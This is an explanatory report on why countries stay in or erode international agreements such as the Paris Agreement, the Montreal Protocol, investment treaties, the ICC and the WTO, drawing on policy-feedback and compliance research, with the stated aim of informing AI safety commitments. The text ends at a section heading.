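# How international agreements create domestic groups that defend them, and what this means for AI safety commitments

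## What decides whether a country stays in an international agreement?

The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord under which countries publish and update their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It has never left the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both exits from Paris came under Donald Trump, whose objections to international bodies went well beyond that agreement. His memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations and treaties, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the 1992 climate convention that underlies the Paris Agreement (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The Montreal Protocol is not on the list, and *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and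 colleagues, 2026) still counts every country in the world as a party to it.

International agreements often do not outlast the governments that sign them, because a new government can leave, or can stay and stop trying to comply. An agreement on AI safety would have the same weakness as a climate accord, since the government that signs it will probably not be in power ten years later. One proposed remedy is to write an agreement so that domestic companies, agencies, local governments or professions come to depend on it and will fight to keep it. It makes sense to check how this remedy has worked for older agreements before relying on it for AI.

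### Joining and leaving

A country usually joins an agreement in stages. Its representative first signs the text to show that the country intends to join. The state later ratifies the agreement, which means it formally accepts the obligations. A treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, as Simmons (2010) points out in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of research on why governments keep their promises. Many agreements also need implementing legislation, a domestic law that turns the international promise into duties that courts and agencies can enforce. Without such a law, a ratified treaty may give a factory owner no new obligation.

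In the United States, the president negotiates a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to it, and the president then ratifies it by submitting a signed instrument of ratification. The Senate can shape what the treaty means in practice by attaching reservations and other conditions to its consent (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Presidents can also join an agreement without the Senate's consent by making an executive agreement. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) reports that Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way. Congress sometimes passes the law that carries out a treaty before the Senate approves the treaty. It did so in 2020 for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Senate approved the amendment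 in 2022.

A government withdraws from an international agreement by formally exiting it, normally through written notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), which announces the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, reproduces the agreement's exit clause. A country can give notice once it has been a party for three years, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice. This delayed the first US withdrawal. Donald Trump announced it in June 2017, but the agreement had come into force only on 4 November 2016, so his administration could not give notice until 4 November 2019. It did so that day, and the United States left a year later, as the timeline of the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program shows. Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. By January 2025 the three years had already passed, so the second exit required only the one-year wait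 and became final on 27 January 2026.

Whether a US president may withdraw from a treaty alone is less settled than the practice suggests. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress and the president generally shared the decision in the nineteenth century. William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on its own in 1899, and over the following century exit by the president alone became normal. Most scholars of the subject now accept it, provided that international law permits the exit and Congress has not forbidden it. In 2020 the Justice Department went further, claiming in a dispute over the Open Skies Treaty that Congress has no power to restrict withdrawal. The treaty lets members make unarmed observation flights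 over one another's territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any exit, and the administration notified the other parties without giving that warning.

Congress responded in 2023 with the first statute that forbids a president to withdraw unilaterally from a Senate-approved treaty. It covers only the North Atlantic Treaty, the founding document of NATO, and nobody knows whether it would hold up. Courts have generally treated such disputes as political questions for the president and Congress to settle, although more recent Supreme Court reasoning makes courts more likely to hear a case in which a president has defied a statute. A plaintiff would still have to show an injury of its own, distinct from any that the general public suffers. An exporter that lost markets because of a withdrawal would therefore make a better plaintiff than a worried citizen.

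Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would need the same degree of approval as joining it. Nevitt and Patel find the idea compelling but note that no court has squarely adopted it. The rule would not have kept the US in the Paris Agreement, which Obama joined without the Senate, but it could have made it harder to leave the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously. Trump withdrew from both, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date the exit from the convention takes effect. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, in which case a president who took office in January 2029 could rejoin both agreements within about 120 days. At the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, US lawmakers, governors and former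 officials were already promising a return to the Paris Agreement, as Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

### Staying in while letting go

Formal membership is a poor measure of whether a country keeps its commitments. A government can withdraw from an agreement, or it can erode the agreement by staying in while delaying, underfunding or loosening the rules that carry it out. It can also keep complying, and countries that do so sometimes strengthen the agreement, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did when they added HFCs to the substances it controls.

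The Montreal Protocol shows why withdrawal and erosion need separate explanations. The United States has never left the treaty, but Congress has halted US payments to the treaty's Multilateral Fund, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026). The fund helps poorer countries switch to safer chemicals and historically drew about a quarter of its revenue from the United States. The same analysis, from April 2026, anticipated Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that would delay parts of the HFC programme, possibly by up to a decade beyond what the statute requires. The fund continues, and in November 2026 the treaty's parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports, though $335 million of that was carried over from earlier years.

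Erosion is harder to see than withdrawal. In an earlier review, *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) observed that compliance is rarely a yes-or-no matter, because governments often behave ambiguously on purpose and agreements leave room for interpretation. She also distinguished compliance from implementation and effectiveness, which people commonly confuse with it. Implementation means adopting domestic rules, which an agency may then fail to apply. Effectiveness means solving the problem, and a country can comply perfectly with an agreement too weak to solve it.

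Erosion may also be harder to fight than withdrawal. A withdrawal begins with a formal notice and takes effect on a known date, so its opponents know what to oppose and when. A missed payment or a late regulation gives them much less to rally against. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) quotes Kevin Fay, the head of an industry coalition, who wanted the United States to keep up its domestic programmes and its support for the international process. The country kept its membership but the payments stopped, so any influence industry had over membership did not extend to the payments.

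### Rival explanations

Most of the reasons researchers give for why governments stay in agreements have little to do with lobbying at home.

One rival explanation is fear of retaliation. No outside authority can force a state to keep most treaties, so, as Simmons explains, an agreement lasts only while each party gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. The other parties punish a breach by cutting off those gains. This explains stable trade agreements well, and it also fits the Montreal Protocol, which provides for trade restrictions against countries that fail to meet its goals. The Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty. In February 2018 the European Commission announced that the EU would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified Paris, but the United States still gave notice of withdrawal 21 months later. Fear of retaliation is the hardest of the rival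 explanations to separate from industry lobbying, because the threat of trade restrictions gives exporters a reason to lobby.

Reputation works more slowly. If a government breaks its word, other governments may be less willing to accept it next time, and the legal scholar Andrew Guzman has argued that a country that signs a treaty pledges its whole reputation. But governments also have a reputation at home, and a president who breaks an agreement can gain a name for listening to voters even as other countries come to trust the government less. A general concern for the country's reputation also doesn't explain why one president left the Paris Agreement but kept the ozone treaty, since the United States had given its word in both.

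Legal obstacles to exit don't explain the difference between these two agreements either. The Senate had approved both the Montreal Protocol and the 1992 climate convention, and Trump left the convention anyway. Such obstacles may still matter for NATO, or in countries where the law gives parliament a vote on withdrawal.

Public opinion could keep a government in an agreement if voters punish broken promises. In survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz, respondents who were told that a policy would violate international law were much more likely to oppose it. Simmons takes this as a sign that legal commitments carry extra weight, but warns that survey answers do not translate easily into pressure at elections. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and few will have a treaty in mind.

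A country may also stay in an agreement because membership requires little of it. Realist scholars, who see power and interest as what drives states, have long accepted that governments mostly observe international law. Hans Morgenthau attributed this largely to coinciding interests or the balance of power. On this view, a government keeps its promises when they require only what it would have done anyway. Governments also choose which agreements to ratify, and they tend to choose the ones they expect to find bearable, so a long record of membership may show only that a treaty is undemanding. This is a serious rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol's durability in particular, if the companies it regulates had substitutes ready to sell.

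The remaining explanation, and the subject of this report, is that organised groups at home defend the agreement. Any case for it needs checking against the other five explanations. A case is persuasive when the government showed a real wish to leave or loosen the rules, a group committed resources to preventing that, and the result is hard to explain without the group's efforts. The Montreal Protocol's absence from the January 2026 list does not meet this standard. Schonhardt had reported six months earlier that a US withdrawal was unlikely, partly because it could hurt American businesses, and the forecast has held so far. But fear of losing export markets would also explain the omission, as would indifference to a treaty that placed little burden on the US. The memorandum gives no reasons for its omissions, and it notes that the president's review was still going on.

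### Beneficiaries and defenders

A beneficiary is a person or organisation that gains from an agreement, whether or not they know it or act on it. Anyone whom the ozone layer protects from skin cancer is a beneficiary of the Montreal Protocol, including people who have never heard of it. A defender is a beneficiary that spends money, effort or political capital to keep an agreement in force. The US Chamber of Commerce comes much closer to being a defender, because it campaigned for the HFC law and for ratification of the Kigali Amendment. The number of beneficiaries is a misleading measure of an agreement's strength, since most of them will do nothing when a government moves to leave.

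The economist Mancur Olson set out the reason in 1965 in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Political effort is worthwhile for a person or company only if their own stake, multiplied by how much the effort raises the chance of success, exceeds the value of the money and time they put in. Suppose a rule brings four companies $50 million a year each and costs 100 million households $3 a year each. A single company could spend $10 million defending the rule and come out ahead if the spending raised the rule's chance of surviving the year by more than 20 percentage points. A household has only $3 at stake, and most people would value an afternoon spent writing to a senator at more than that, even if one letter were certain to settle the matter. The rule may well survive, although it costs the public $300 million a year and brings the companies $200 million.

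Economists call the companies' interest concentrated and the households' interest diffuse. This difference is usually seen as harmful, and Simmons lists the influence of well-organised interests among the ways domestic politics can leave a whole society worse off. Some scholars she reviews see international agreements as a way to restrain such groups. The remedy discussed here instead tries to recruit them, by giving a few organisations a large stake in an agreement's survival. This is meant to correct an imbalance in agreements on the environment or safety, which tend to spread their benefits thinly over the public and concentrate their costs on a few industries, leaving them with many beneficiaries, few defenders and some determined opponents.

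Small groups do not always win. Four companies can each wait for the other three to pay for a campaign, and a large public can influence policy once it has an organisation or an election to act through. Xinyuan Dai, whose work Simmons discusses in her later review, gives more weight to large groups. In Dai's account, the monitoring bodies that treaties set up publish information about what governments have done, and voters who care about the agreement use it to punish governments that break their promises. This requires many voters to favour compliance and the information to be new to them. Where opponents of the agreement dominate elections, monitoring gives a government little reason to comply.

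## How can an agreement create people who defend it?

An agreement that bans a chemical costs some companies money at first, because they have to stop selling a product that works and pay for factories to make a substitute. If those companies later defend the agreement, something must have changed their interests.

In theory, an agreement creates its defenders in steps. Implementing legislation changes what companies must do or what things cost, for example by banning an older chemical or taxing it heavily. Companies respond by building plants and training staff. An agency hires inspectors, and laboratories open to do the testing that permits require. All of these organisations would now lose income if the rule were repealed. Some of them form an association, or use an existing one, to get early warning of threats to the rule and share the cost of fighting them. A later government that wants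 to leave the agreement then faces their lobbyists and lawyers, as well as legislators from the districts where the plants are, and may decide that leaving is not worth the trouble.

Any of these steps can fail. Companies may put off investing because they expect a repeal, or the new plant may earn just as much without the rule. Each company may leave the lobbying to the others, or the government may not care what any of them think. The process works equally well for bad rules, and much of what researchers know about it comes from studying tariffs, pensions and farm programmes, whose defenders were often protecting their own income at other people's expense.

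### Policies that change politics

In a 1935 book on the American tariff, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterwards, political scientists still mostly studied how politics produces policies. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) reviewed the research that had begun to examine how policies shape politics, which researchers call policy feedback. Once a policy is in force, it changes who has interests, resources and organisation, and so changes later politics.

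Pierson distinguishes between the resources and incentives that a policy gives people and its influence on how they understand their situation. Pensions for veterans of the American Civil War, an example Pierson takes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, show the first effect. Veterans organised to demand better pensions after Congress had made them more generous, so the organised support came after the policy.

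The details of a policy affect who organises. In the 1930s Sweden's Social Democrats supported farm prices without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped to ally them with urban workers. In the United States, the New Deal's farm programmes instead brought large southern cotton growers together with better-off midwestern grain farmers. The programmes strengthened these farmers' lobby, which often joined conservatives in Congress to oppose other policies that urban liberals wanted. The same could happen with an international agreement if the companies it enriches defend the parts that pay them and resist tightening the rest.

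Feedback can also work without much lobbying. People make plans around a policy, and those plans make it hard to change, which Pierson calls lock-in. US Social Security pays today's pensions out of today's contributions. If it switched to private savings, current workers would have to pay for their parents' retirement and save for their own as well. Pierson thinks this is part of why Ronald Reagan could not privatise it on a large scale. In Britain, Labour and Conservative governments had kept replacing each other's pension plans, so no comparable earnings-related scheme had matured, and Margaret Thatcher was able to move pensions a long way towards private provision.

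Lock-in is hard to study because it often produces no visible conflict. If nobody tries to leave a treaty, that may be because leaving has become unthinkable or because nobody cares about the treaty. Pierson advises comparing such a case with a similar one where lock-in did not happen, as in the pension example.

Pierson acknowledged that most of the evidence consisted of persuasive examples and that nobody knew how common such effects were. Twenty years later, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) found that researchers had still concentrated on policies that succeeded in building support. They also examined failures, including the Model Cities programme of the 1960s, which was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes in Congress, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. Each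 place got too little to fight for, and within a few years the government had merged the programme into another funding stream.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had a different weakness. It closed loopholes that were valuable to a few industries to simplify the tax system for everyone. But Congress did not change its procedures for writing tax law, so the industries went back to the same committees and got new loopholes. Airline deregulation in 1978 also spread its benefits widely, but it lasted. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that Congress had arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. This left the airlines without an agency they could ask for protection. A reform can therefore survive with few committed defenders if it removes the institutions its opponents would use.

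Patashnik and Zelizer also report that laws passed over more opposition are more likely to be amended later, which fits badly with the legal scholar Jide Nzelibe's thesis that treaties ratified almost without a fight are more fragile. They cite an estimate by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that a US spending programme has about a 1% chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, with a higher risk under a Congress whose partisan make-up differs from that of the Congress that created it. At 1% a year, roughly nine in ten programmes would last ten years. The rate may be different for international agreements, but if most policies survive anyway, the survival of one that has defenders is weak evidence that the defenders protected it.

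### An example with invented numbers

A firm can oppose a rule and later defend it just because it expects its profits to come from a different source. In an invented example, a firm earns $40 million a year from an industrial solvent that a proposed treaty would ban. The firm could spend $100 million converting its plant to make a safer substitute, which would earn $45 million a year as long as the ban kept cheaper alternatives off the market. It expects the market to last ten more years and, for simplicity, values future money the same as today's. With the ban, it would make $450 million minus the cost of converting, or $350 million. Without the ban, it would make $400 million. The treaty would cost the firm $50 million, so it lobbies against ratification.

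The firm loses that fight and converts its plant. Five years later, a new government proposes to leave the treaty and lift the ban. Over the remaining five years, the substitute will earn the firm another $225 million if the ban stays, but only $75 million if it is lifted, because rivals abroad will sell the old solvent again. The firm could return to making the solvent, but rebuilding the old line would cost $300 million and bring in only $200 million. Lifting the ban would therefore cost the firm $150 million, so it now lobbies to keep the treaty.

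If customers instead found that the substitute works better, and would pay the same for it even with the old solvent back on sale, the firm would earn $225 million whatever the government did. It would then have no reason to spend anything on defending the treaty.

| Invented example, in $ millions | Profit to come with the ban | Profit to come without the ban | What the ban is worth to the firm |
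|---|---|---|---|
| Before converting, ten years left | 350 | 400 | −50 |
| After converting, five years left | 225 | 75 | +150 |
| After converting, five years left, substitute sells equally well without the ban | 225 | 225 | 0 |

The $100 million spent on the conversion affects only the first row. By the fifth year that money is gone whether or not the ban survives, and the firm would have the same $150 million at stake if converting had cost $10 million or $500 million. A firm's reason to lobby is the future return that the rule protects, not the money it has already spent. The conversion matters only because it changed what the firm can profitably sell from then on. A rule-dependent investment is money already spent whose future return falls if the government drops the rule. The firm has one in the second row but not in the third.

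The size of an investment is therefore a poor guide to its owner's politics. A large part of the dispute over what sustained the ozone treaty is whether the chemical maker DuPont belongs in the second row or the third. Similarly, a company that has already received a grant for its factory loses nothing when the grant programme ends, unless it was counting on further payments or on sales that the programme supports. Whether companies were counting on either is one thing to check for the Inflation Reduction Act, the US clean-energy law of 2022.

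Simmons similarly distinguishes between the burdens a government takes on when it joins an agreement, such as the effort of getting it ratified, and the consequences it faces only if it breaks its promise. Taking on the burdens of joining can show other countries that the government is sincere. But the leaders who did so may be out of office when the agreement comes under threat, and only the consequences of breaking it give their successors a reason to stay.

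The firm will also convert only if it expects the ban to last. Suppose it must choose before it knows whether the ban will survive, a repeal would come straight after the conversion, and a firm that has not converted must close if the ban stays. If the ban survives, converting yields $350 million and refusing yields nothing. If the ban falls, refusing yields $400 million, while converting yields $50 million, since the substitute would bring in $150 million over ten years and converting costs $100 million. Paying another $300 million to rebuild the solvent line would leave the firm with less. The firm therefore converts only if it thinks the ban is more likely than not to survive.

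If every firm in the industry expects a repeal, few will build the plants that would give them a reason to oppose it. Pierson describes the same effect in the adoption of new technologies, where people choose the option they expect others to choose and so make the expectation come true. An agreement that seems unlikely to last at the start may therefore never gain the defenders who would have kept it in place.

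### Dai's model of domestic pressure

Policy feedback explains how groups come to want a rule kept. Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) models when a government will listen to those groups. The model uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what people expect others to do.

The players are a government that wants to stay in office and domestic groups, some of which gain if the government complies with an international agreement and some of which lose. The government decides how far to comply, knowing that the groups will have imperfect knowledge of what it has done and will reward or punish it at the next election according to how they think they have fared.

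Each group's effect on the outcome then depends on its electoral leverage (how much its support changes the government's chance of staying in office) and its information (how well it can tell whether the government has complied). A group with many votes cannot reward the government for complying or punish it for failing to if it has no idea what the government has done, and even a well-informed group has little influence if its votes would never change an election result.

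A much simplified version of Dai's mathematics, again with invented numbers, shows how a group's voting power and its chance of noticing combine. If a group would take a share *v* of the vote away from a government that acted against its interests, and has a chance *q* of noticing, the government loses *v* × *q* on average by disappointing that group. Suppose supporters of an agreement make up 12% of voters but have only a 20% chance of noticing a violation, while opponents make up 3% and have a 90% chance of noticing compliance, because they pay for it. The government would lose an average of 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 percentage points of the vote by breaking its promise and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 by keeping it, so it breaks the promise.

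A monitoring body set up under the agreement then begins to publish each country's record, which doubles the supporters' chance of noticing a violation from 20% to 40%. Breaking the promise would now lose the government 4.8 points, so it complies. The reports would not have changed its decision if the supporters had already known about violations, or if they had been only 2% of voters.

The model therefore predicts that countries with the same treaty obligations will comply to different degrees, depending on which groups have votes and information in each. Dai (2007), in the book chapter *Compliance mechanisms*, says that theories about governments rewarding and punishing one another have tended to neglect this variation. Dai's example in the 2005 article is the European acid rain regime, a set of agreements under which European countries cut air pollution that crosses their borders. The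 model also implies that democracy can help or hurt compliance, because elections make a government more responsive to whichever groups have leverage, and those groups may lose from compliance. For instance, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that limit subsidies benefit many consumers, but the producers who want subsidies usually follow the subject much more closely.

A compliance constituency is a domestic group that wants its government to keep an international promise and can reward or punish that government. In Dai's account, such a group can exist before the agreement does. People who lived beside an acidified lake wanted cleaner air whatever their government had signed, and monitoring helps them hold it to its commitments. Feedback theory adds that an agreement can also create constituencies, such as a firm that has invested in new equipment because of it. That firm is well informed,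 because it will know within days if an agency delays a regulation it relies on. But it has almost no votes, so its leverage has to come from jobs, donations or expertise the government needs. The simplified arithmetic leaves out how these turn into votes.

### Opponents organise too

International rules can also mobilize the people who lose from them. *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions*, by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, models this problem. In an early version, described in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, an international institution first decides whether to send a message, such as an announcement that a government has broken the rules. Two groups inside the country, one for compliance and one against, then choose at the same time how much effort to put in. The chance that the government complies depends on the effort of one side relative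 to the other.

If both sides respond to the message by doubling their efforts, the odds don't change. Messages make the most difference when the two sides are about equally strong. Suppose the chance of compliance equals the supporters' share of the total effort, and the opponents' effort stays fixed. When the sides are equal, a 10% increase in the supporters' effort raises the chance of compliance from 50% to about 52.4%. When the supporters supply only a tenth of the total, the same increase raises it from 10% to about 10.9%. A side that is already far ahead also gains little, because it was likely to win anyway.

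Chaudoin studies Kenya's 2013 election. The International Criminal Court had charged two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, over the violence that followed the 2007 election, in which they had been on opposite sides. The charges gave them a common interest in defying the court, and they ran together. Kenyatta won the presidency, although the charges seem to have reduced his support considerably in regions where he had been moderately popular, which is where the model predicts such pressure should work. Where his support had been very strong or very weak, he did about as well as earlier polls suggested. Helfer and Showalter (2017), in *Opposing International Justice*, describe the wide range of strategies that Kenya's government then used against the prosecutions, which ended in dismissal.

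A criminal charge against a candidate is an extreme case, since the people who stood to lose from compliance were running for the highest office and risked prison. But similar reactions happen in ordinary regulation. Pierson cites David Vogel's study of the US regulatory laws of the early 1970s, many of which covered companies across a wide range of industries. Executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or grocers discovered a common interest, and they created or revived organisations that represented business as a whole. One was the US Chamber of Commerce, which decades later campaigned for the HFC law.

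A reader of the blog post objected that Chaudoin had picked the wrong starting point. The older argument compared a country before and after it joins an institution. Before joining, the industries that benefit from the existing policy are already organised and lobbying hard, while exporters who would gain from a change have barely begun. The exporters have far more room to increase their lobbying than the industries do, so joining should help the exporters on balance. The blogger replied that groups don't lobby at full strength for a policy that no one is challenging, and that established groups often do more when they are challenged. Both points are plausible, and which matters more depends on how hard opponents of the change were already lobbying.

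Most of Dai's reasoning holds despite Chaudoin's objection. Leverage and information still matter, but they have to be assessed for both sides, after each has had the chance to respond. Publicity or a new group of supporters therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen an agreement.

Rule-dependent investment holds up better against the objection than publicity does, because it can turn opponents into supporters. Suppose five firms like the one in the solvent example together stand to lose $250 million from the ban before they convert. Five years after converting, they stand to lose $750 million from its repeal. Customers who must pay more for the substitute and any producers that never converted will still object, so an estimate of the agreement's strength has to include them. If the substitute sells just as well without the ban, the five firms will neither defend nor oppose it, which still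 leaves the agreement better off than when they opposed it.

### Where there are no competitive elections

Dai's model depends on elections at one point, where it treats a group's leverage as its power over whether the government stays in office. Where one party rules and no rival can replace it, votes don't give a group that power, but the leaders can still lose office in other ways. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *How political competition affects government policy* treats the danger of overthrow as a dictator's equivalent of losing an election, and gives Louis XVI of France and Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania as examples of rulers who were overthrown. A group might then have leverage because it could add to unrest or split the leadership.

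Few companies would threaten a ruling party with either. A group could more realistically gain influence by supplying something the party needs, such as growth, tax revenue, technical skill or the loyalty of a province. A state-owned company whose plant depends on the agreement's rules might argue its case through the ministry that oversees it, and a ministry whose budget comes from running the agreement might argue on its own behalf. A published report on a violation helps voters in a democracy punish their government, but in a one-party state the report has to reach senior officials who can act on it, and those officials may be the ones who ordered the violation. Domestic defenders could still exist in such a state, but their influence would probably depend on internal alliances that outsiders have trouble seeing, so other countries would find it harder to rely on them.

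### What to check in each case

Five conditions follow from all this, and an agreement can meet some of them and still fail for lack of another.

The first is rule-dependent income, which is what an organisation would lose if the rule disappeared, even after adapting as well as it could. Its total investment overstates this loss, as the solvent example showed. If the new product sells well at a similar price in places that never adopted the rule, its makers would lose little if the rule disappeared.

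The organisation must also know what it stands to lose. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to cover prescription drugs. Better-off pensioners were to pay an extra premium, which reached $800 a year for the richest. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins. A company with a finance department is less likely than a member of the public to misjudge what it stands to lose, but a supplier two steps removed from a regulation may not know that its orders depend on that regulation.

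People who know they benefit from an agreement still need to organise, because each would prefer that someone else paid for the campaign to defend it. Policies can help them organise, sometimes by accident. Sweden put trade unions in charge of unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union. The American Association of Retired Persons grew by selling its members insurance for costs that public programmes did not cover. Both organisations could then use their large memberships to influence politics. Pierson suggests that such effects are likely to be strongest where interest groups are not yet well established, so an agreement may have more effect in a new industry than in an old one. An agreement could give an association official work, such as training inspectors or keeping a register. The danger is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the interests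 of those they regulate or employ. Pierson notes that when a policy depends on a group's information and skilled staff, the group finds it easier to get the policies it wants.

Defenders need access to whoever makes the decision. Betz (2018), in *Domestic Institutions, Trade Disputes, and the Monitoring and Enforcement of International Law*, points out that interest groups often know when a foreign government has broken trade rules and harmed them, but they cannot take the case to the WTO's dispute system and must persuade their own government to do it. Betz argues that electoral rules help to explain why some governments do so more than others. Defenders may also need access to different branches of government for different decisions. In the United States, a president may withdraw from a treaty with little regard for Congress, while Congress controls the money for carrying it out. An industry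 with allies on the right congressional committee can therefore save the funding but fail to prevent withdrawal, and one with allies in the White House can prevent withdrawal but lose the funding.

Timing is the last condition, and the easiest to get wrong when drafting an agreement. When Congress created Social Security in 1935, it scheduled the payroll tax to begin in 1937 and retirement benefits in 1942, so workers would have paid for five years before any retired person drew a monthly pension. In 1939 Congress moved the start of benefits up to 1940 and made them more generous, and further changes in 1950 strengthened the programme again. Medicare, passed in 1965, was running within a year.

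Companies have the most reason to defend a rule just after they have invested in complying with it. In the solvent example, the ban is worth $300 million to the firm the day after it converts, $150 million after five years and $30 million when only one year of the market is left. Unless the rule keeps attracting new investment, its defenders have less at stake each year. Companies do not defend the rule before they convert. A long phase-in saves them money and may be necessary to get an agreement signed, but it can also give opponents two or three elections in which to undo the agreement before any company has a plant to protect.

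## Do agreements that were hard to ratify last longer?

In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, the legal scholar Jide Nzelibe (2018) argues that an easy ratification is a warning sign. A treaty ratified with almost no domestic fight, which Nzelibe calls a consensus treaty, has never needed supporters who would spend money or political capital on it, so few people defend it when a later government attacks it. A treaty that passed narrowly already has supporters who have defeated its opponents once.

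Nzelibe suggests two ways a fight over ratification could help a treaty last. The prospect of a fight puts off people with only a passing interest in the treaty, leaving the committed supporters. The fight itself may then unite those supporters and give them practice at winning. Most of the evidence for this second effect comes from outside treaty-making, such as research on the stability of political parties formed during revolutions.

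### Why an easy treaty might be a weak one

The argument rests largely on comparing trade agreements, which legislatures tend to contest, with bilateral investment treaties, which they mostly approve with little opposition. An investment treaty commits two countries to protect each other's investors. It usually lets an investor who claims mistreatment take the host government to an arbitration tribunal instead of that country's courts.

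In practice, these investment treaties often bind only one side, although they look mutual. If Bolivia left a treaty with the United States and seized American-owned property, it would risk little direct retaliation, because the US Constitution forbids the government from seizing Bolivian property without compensation. By contrast, a country that raises its tariffs can expect its trading partners to raise theirs. Industries that compete with imports in those partner countries will support the retaliation, so protectionists help enforce free trade.

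Investment treaties also spread their benefits thinly across every company that might one day have a dispute abroad. Most of these companies will never bring a claim, and a large investor can often write private arbitration into its own contract with the host government.

The costs are hard to predict, so the people who will bear them don't know to object. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the Canadian methanol distributor Methanex challenged California's ban on a gasoline additive. The United States won this case and every other NAFTA investor claim against it that tribunals had decided by 2016, 13 in all. But the case alarmed people who had paid no attention to arbitration before. In 2015 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a very similar example to campaign against the investor provisions of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement among 12 countries.

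Nzelibe finds this pattern in the history of investment treaties. The US Senate approved the first American treaties unanimously and with hardly any debate. Labour unions, which had fought trade agreements for years, stayed away from the hearings, and large multinationals did not lobby for the treaties either. In Latin America, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela later left the convention that created the World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes, and their leaders seem to have suffered little political damage at home. India reviewed all its investment treaties after losing a single case.

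The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, is Nzelibe's other example of a consensus treaty. African governments joined with little debate about whether the Court might prosecute their own leaders. When it did, many of these governments turned against it. Burundi, Gambia and South Africa announced in 2016 that they would leave, and in February 2017 the African Union backed a mass withdrawal.

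The WTO had meanwhile issued rulings that were at least as intrusive, and Congress twice repealed a tax break for exporters because of them. Yet in 2000 the House of Representatives voted 363 to 56 against leaving the WTO. Nzelibe attributes this result to exporters, who had a lot to lose and knew who their opponents were.

The contrast does not show that ratification fights made trade agreements last longer. Trade agreements have concentrated winners and credible threats of retaliation, and either could keep an agreement in force even if it had been ratified without a fight. These features also explain why trade agreements provoke fights.

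### Exits since 2018

The warning about unpredictable costs has proved correct. European governments signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, largely to protect their companies' investments in the energy industries of the former Soviet bloc. Investors later used it to bring claims against western European governments, including the Netherlands over its plan to phase out coal power. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since left. In 2020, 23 EU members also agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves. That is weaker evidence, because the EU's highest court had ruled two years earlier that the arbitration clauses in such treaties conflicted with EU law.

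Easy ratification may make an investment treaty more likely to fail, but most investment treaties are still in force. In *Divided We Fall, United We Prosper*, McWard and Park (2024) count 2,898 signed bilateral treaties, of which 2,343 were in force, and some of the others never took effect. Ecuador also rejoined the World Bank's arbitration system in 2021.

The mass withdrawal from the International Criminal Court did not happen either, and the Court still has around 120 members. Gambia reversed its decision to leave after an election brought in a new president, and South Africa did so after an opposition party won a court ruling that the government could not leave without parliament's approval. Neither reversal depended on a group that had fought for ratification. Burundi left in 2017, and the Philippines left in 2019 after the Court's prosecutor began to examine killings in its war on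 drugs. In 2025 Hungary gave notice, and the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they would leave too.

The WTO is a harder case for Nzelibe, who in 2018 called its dispute settlement system remarkably resilient. That system depended on the Appellate Body, a standing panel of seven judges, three of whom had to hear each appeal. Nzelibe mentions in a footnote that the United States had blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016. The Trump administration then blocked every new appointment, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued the block. A government that loses a dispute can now prevent the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal, because the Appellate Body cannot hear it.

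The United States then stopped observing many of the WTO's basic rules on tariffs. In April 2025 Donald Trump announced higher tariffs on almost every trading partner. China retaliated, but the European Union and Japan accepted higher US tariffs in negotiated deals, so the threat of retaliation restrained the United States much less than Nzelibe's account suggests. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had based on an emergency-powers law, in cases that importers helped bring. The administration replaced those tariffs with new ones under other laws.

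The United States has stayed in the WTO. Exporters could defeat a proposal to leave because it came to a vote, so they knew which legislators to lobby and by when. Blocking a WTO judge requires no vote in Congress, and few exporters would notice the effect on their sales that year. Nzelibe's argument has therefore been more accurate about withdrawal from trade agreements than about their erosion.

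### How NAFTA survived April 2017

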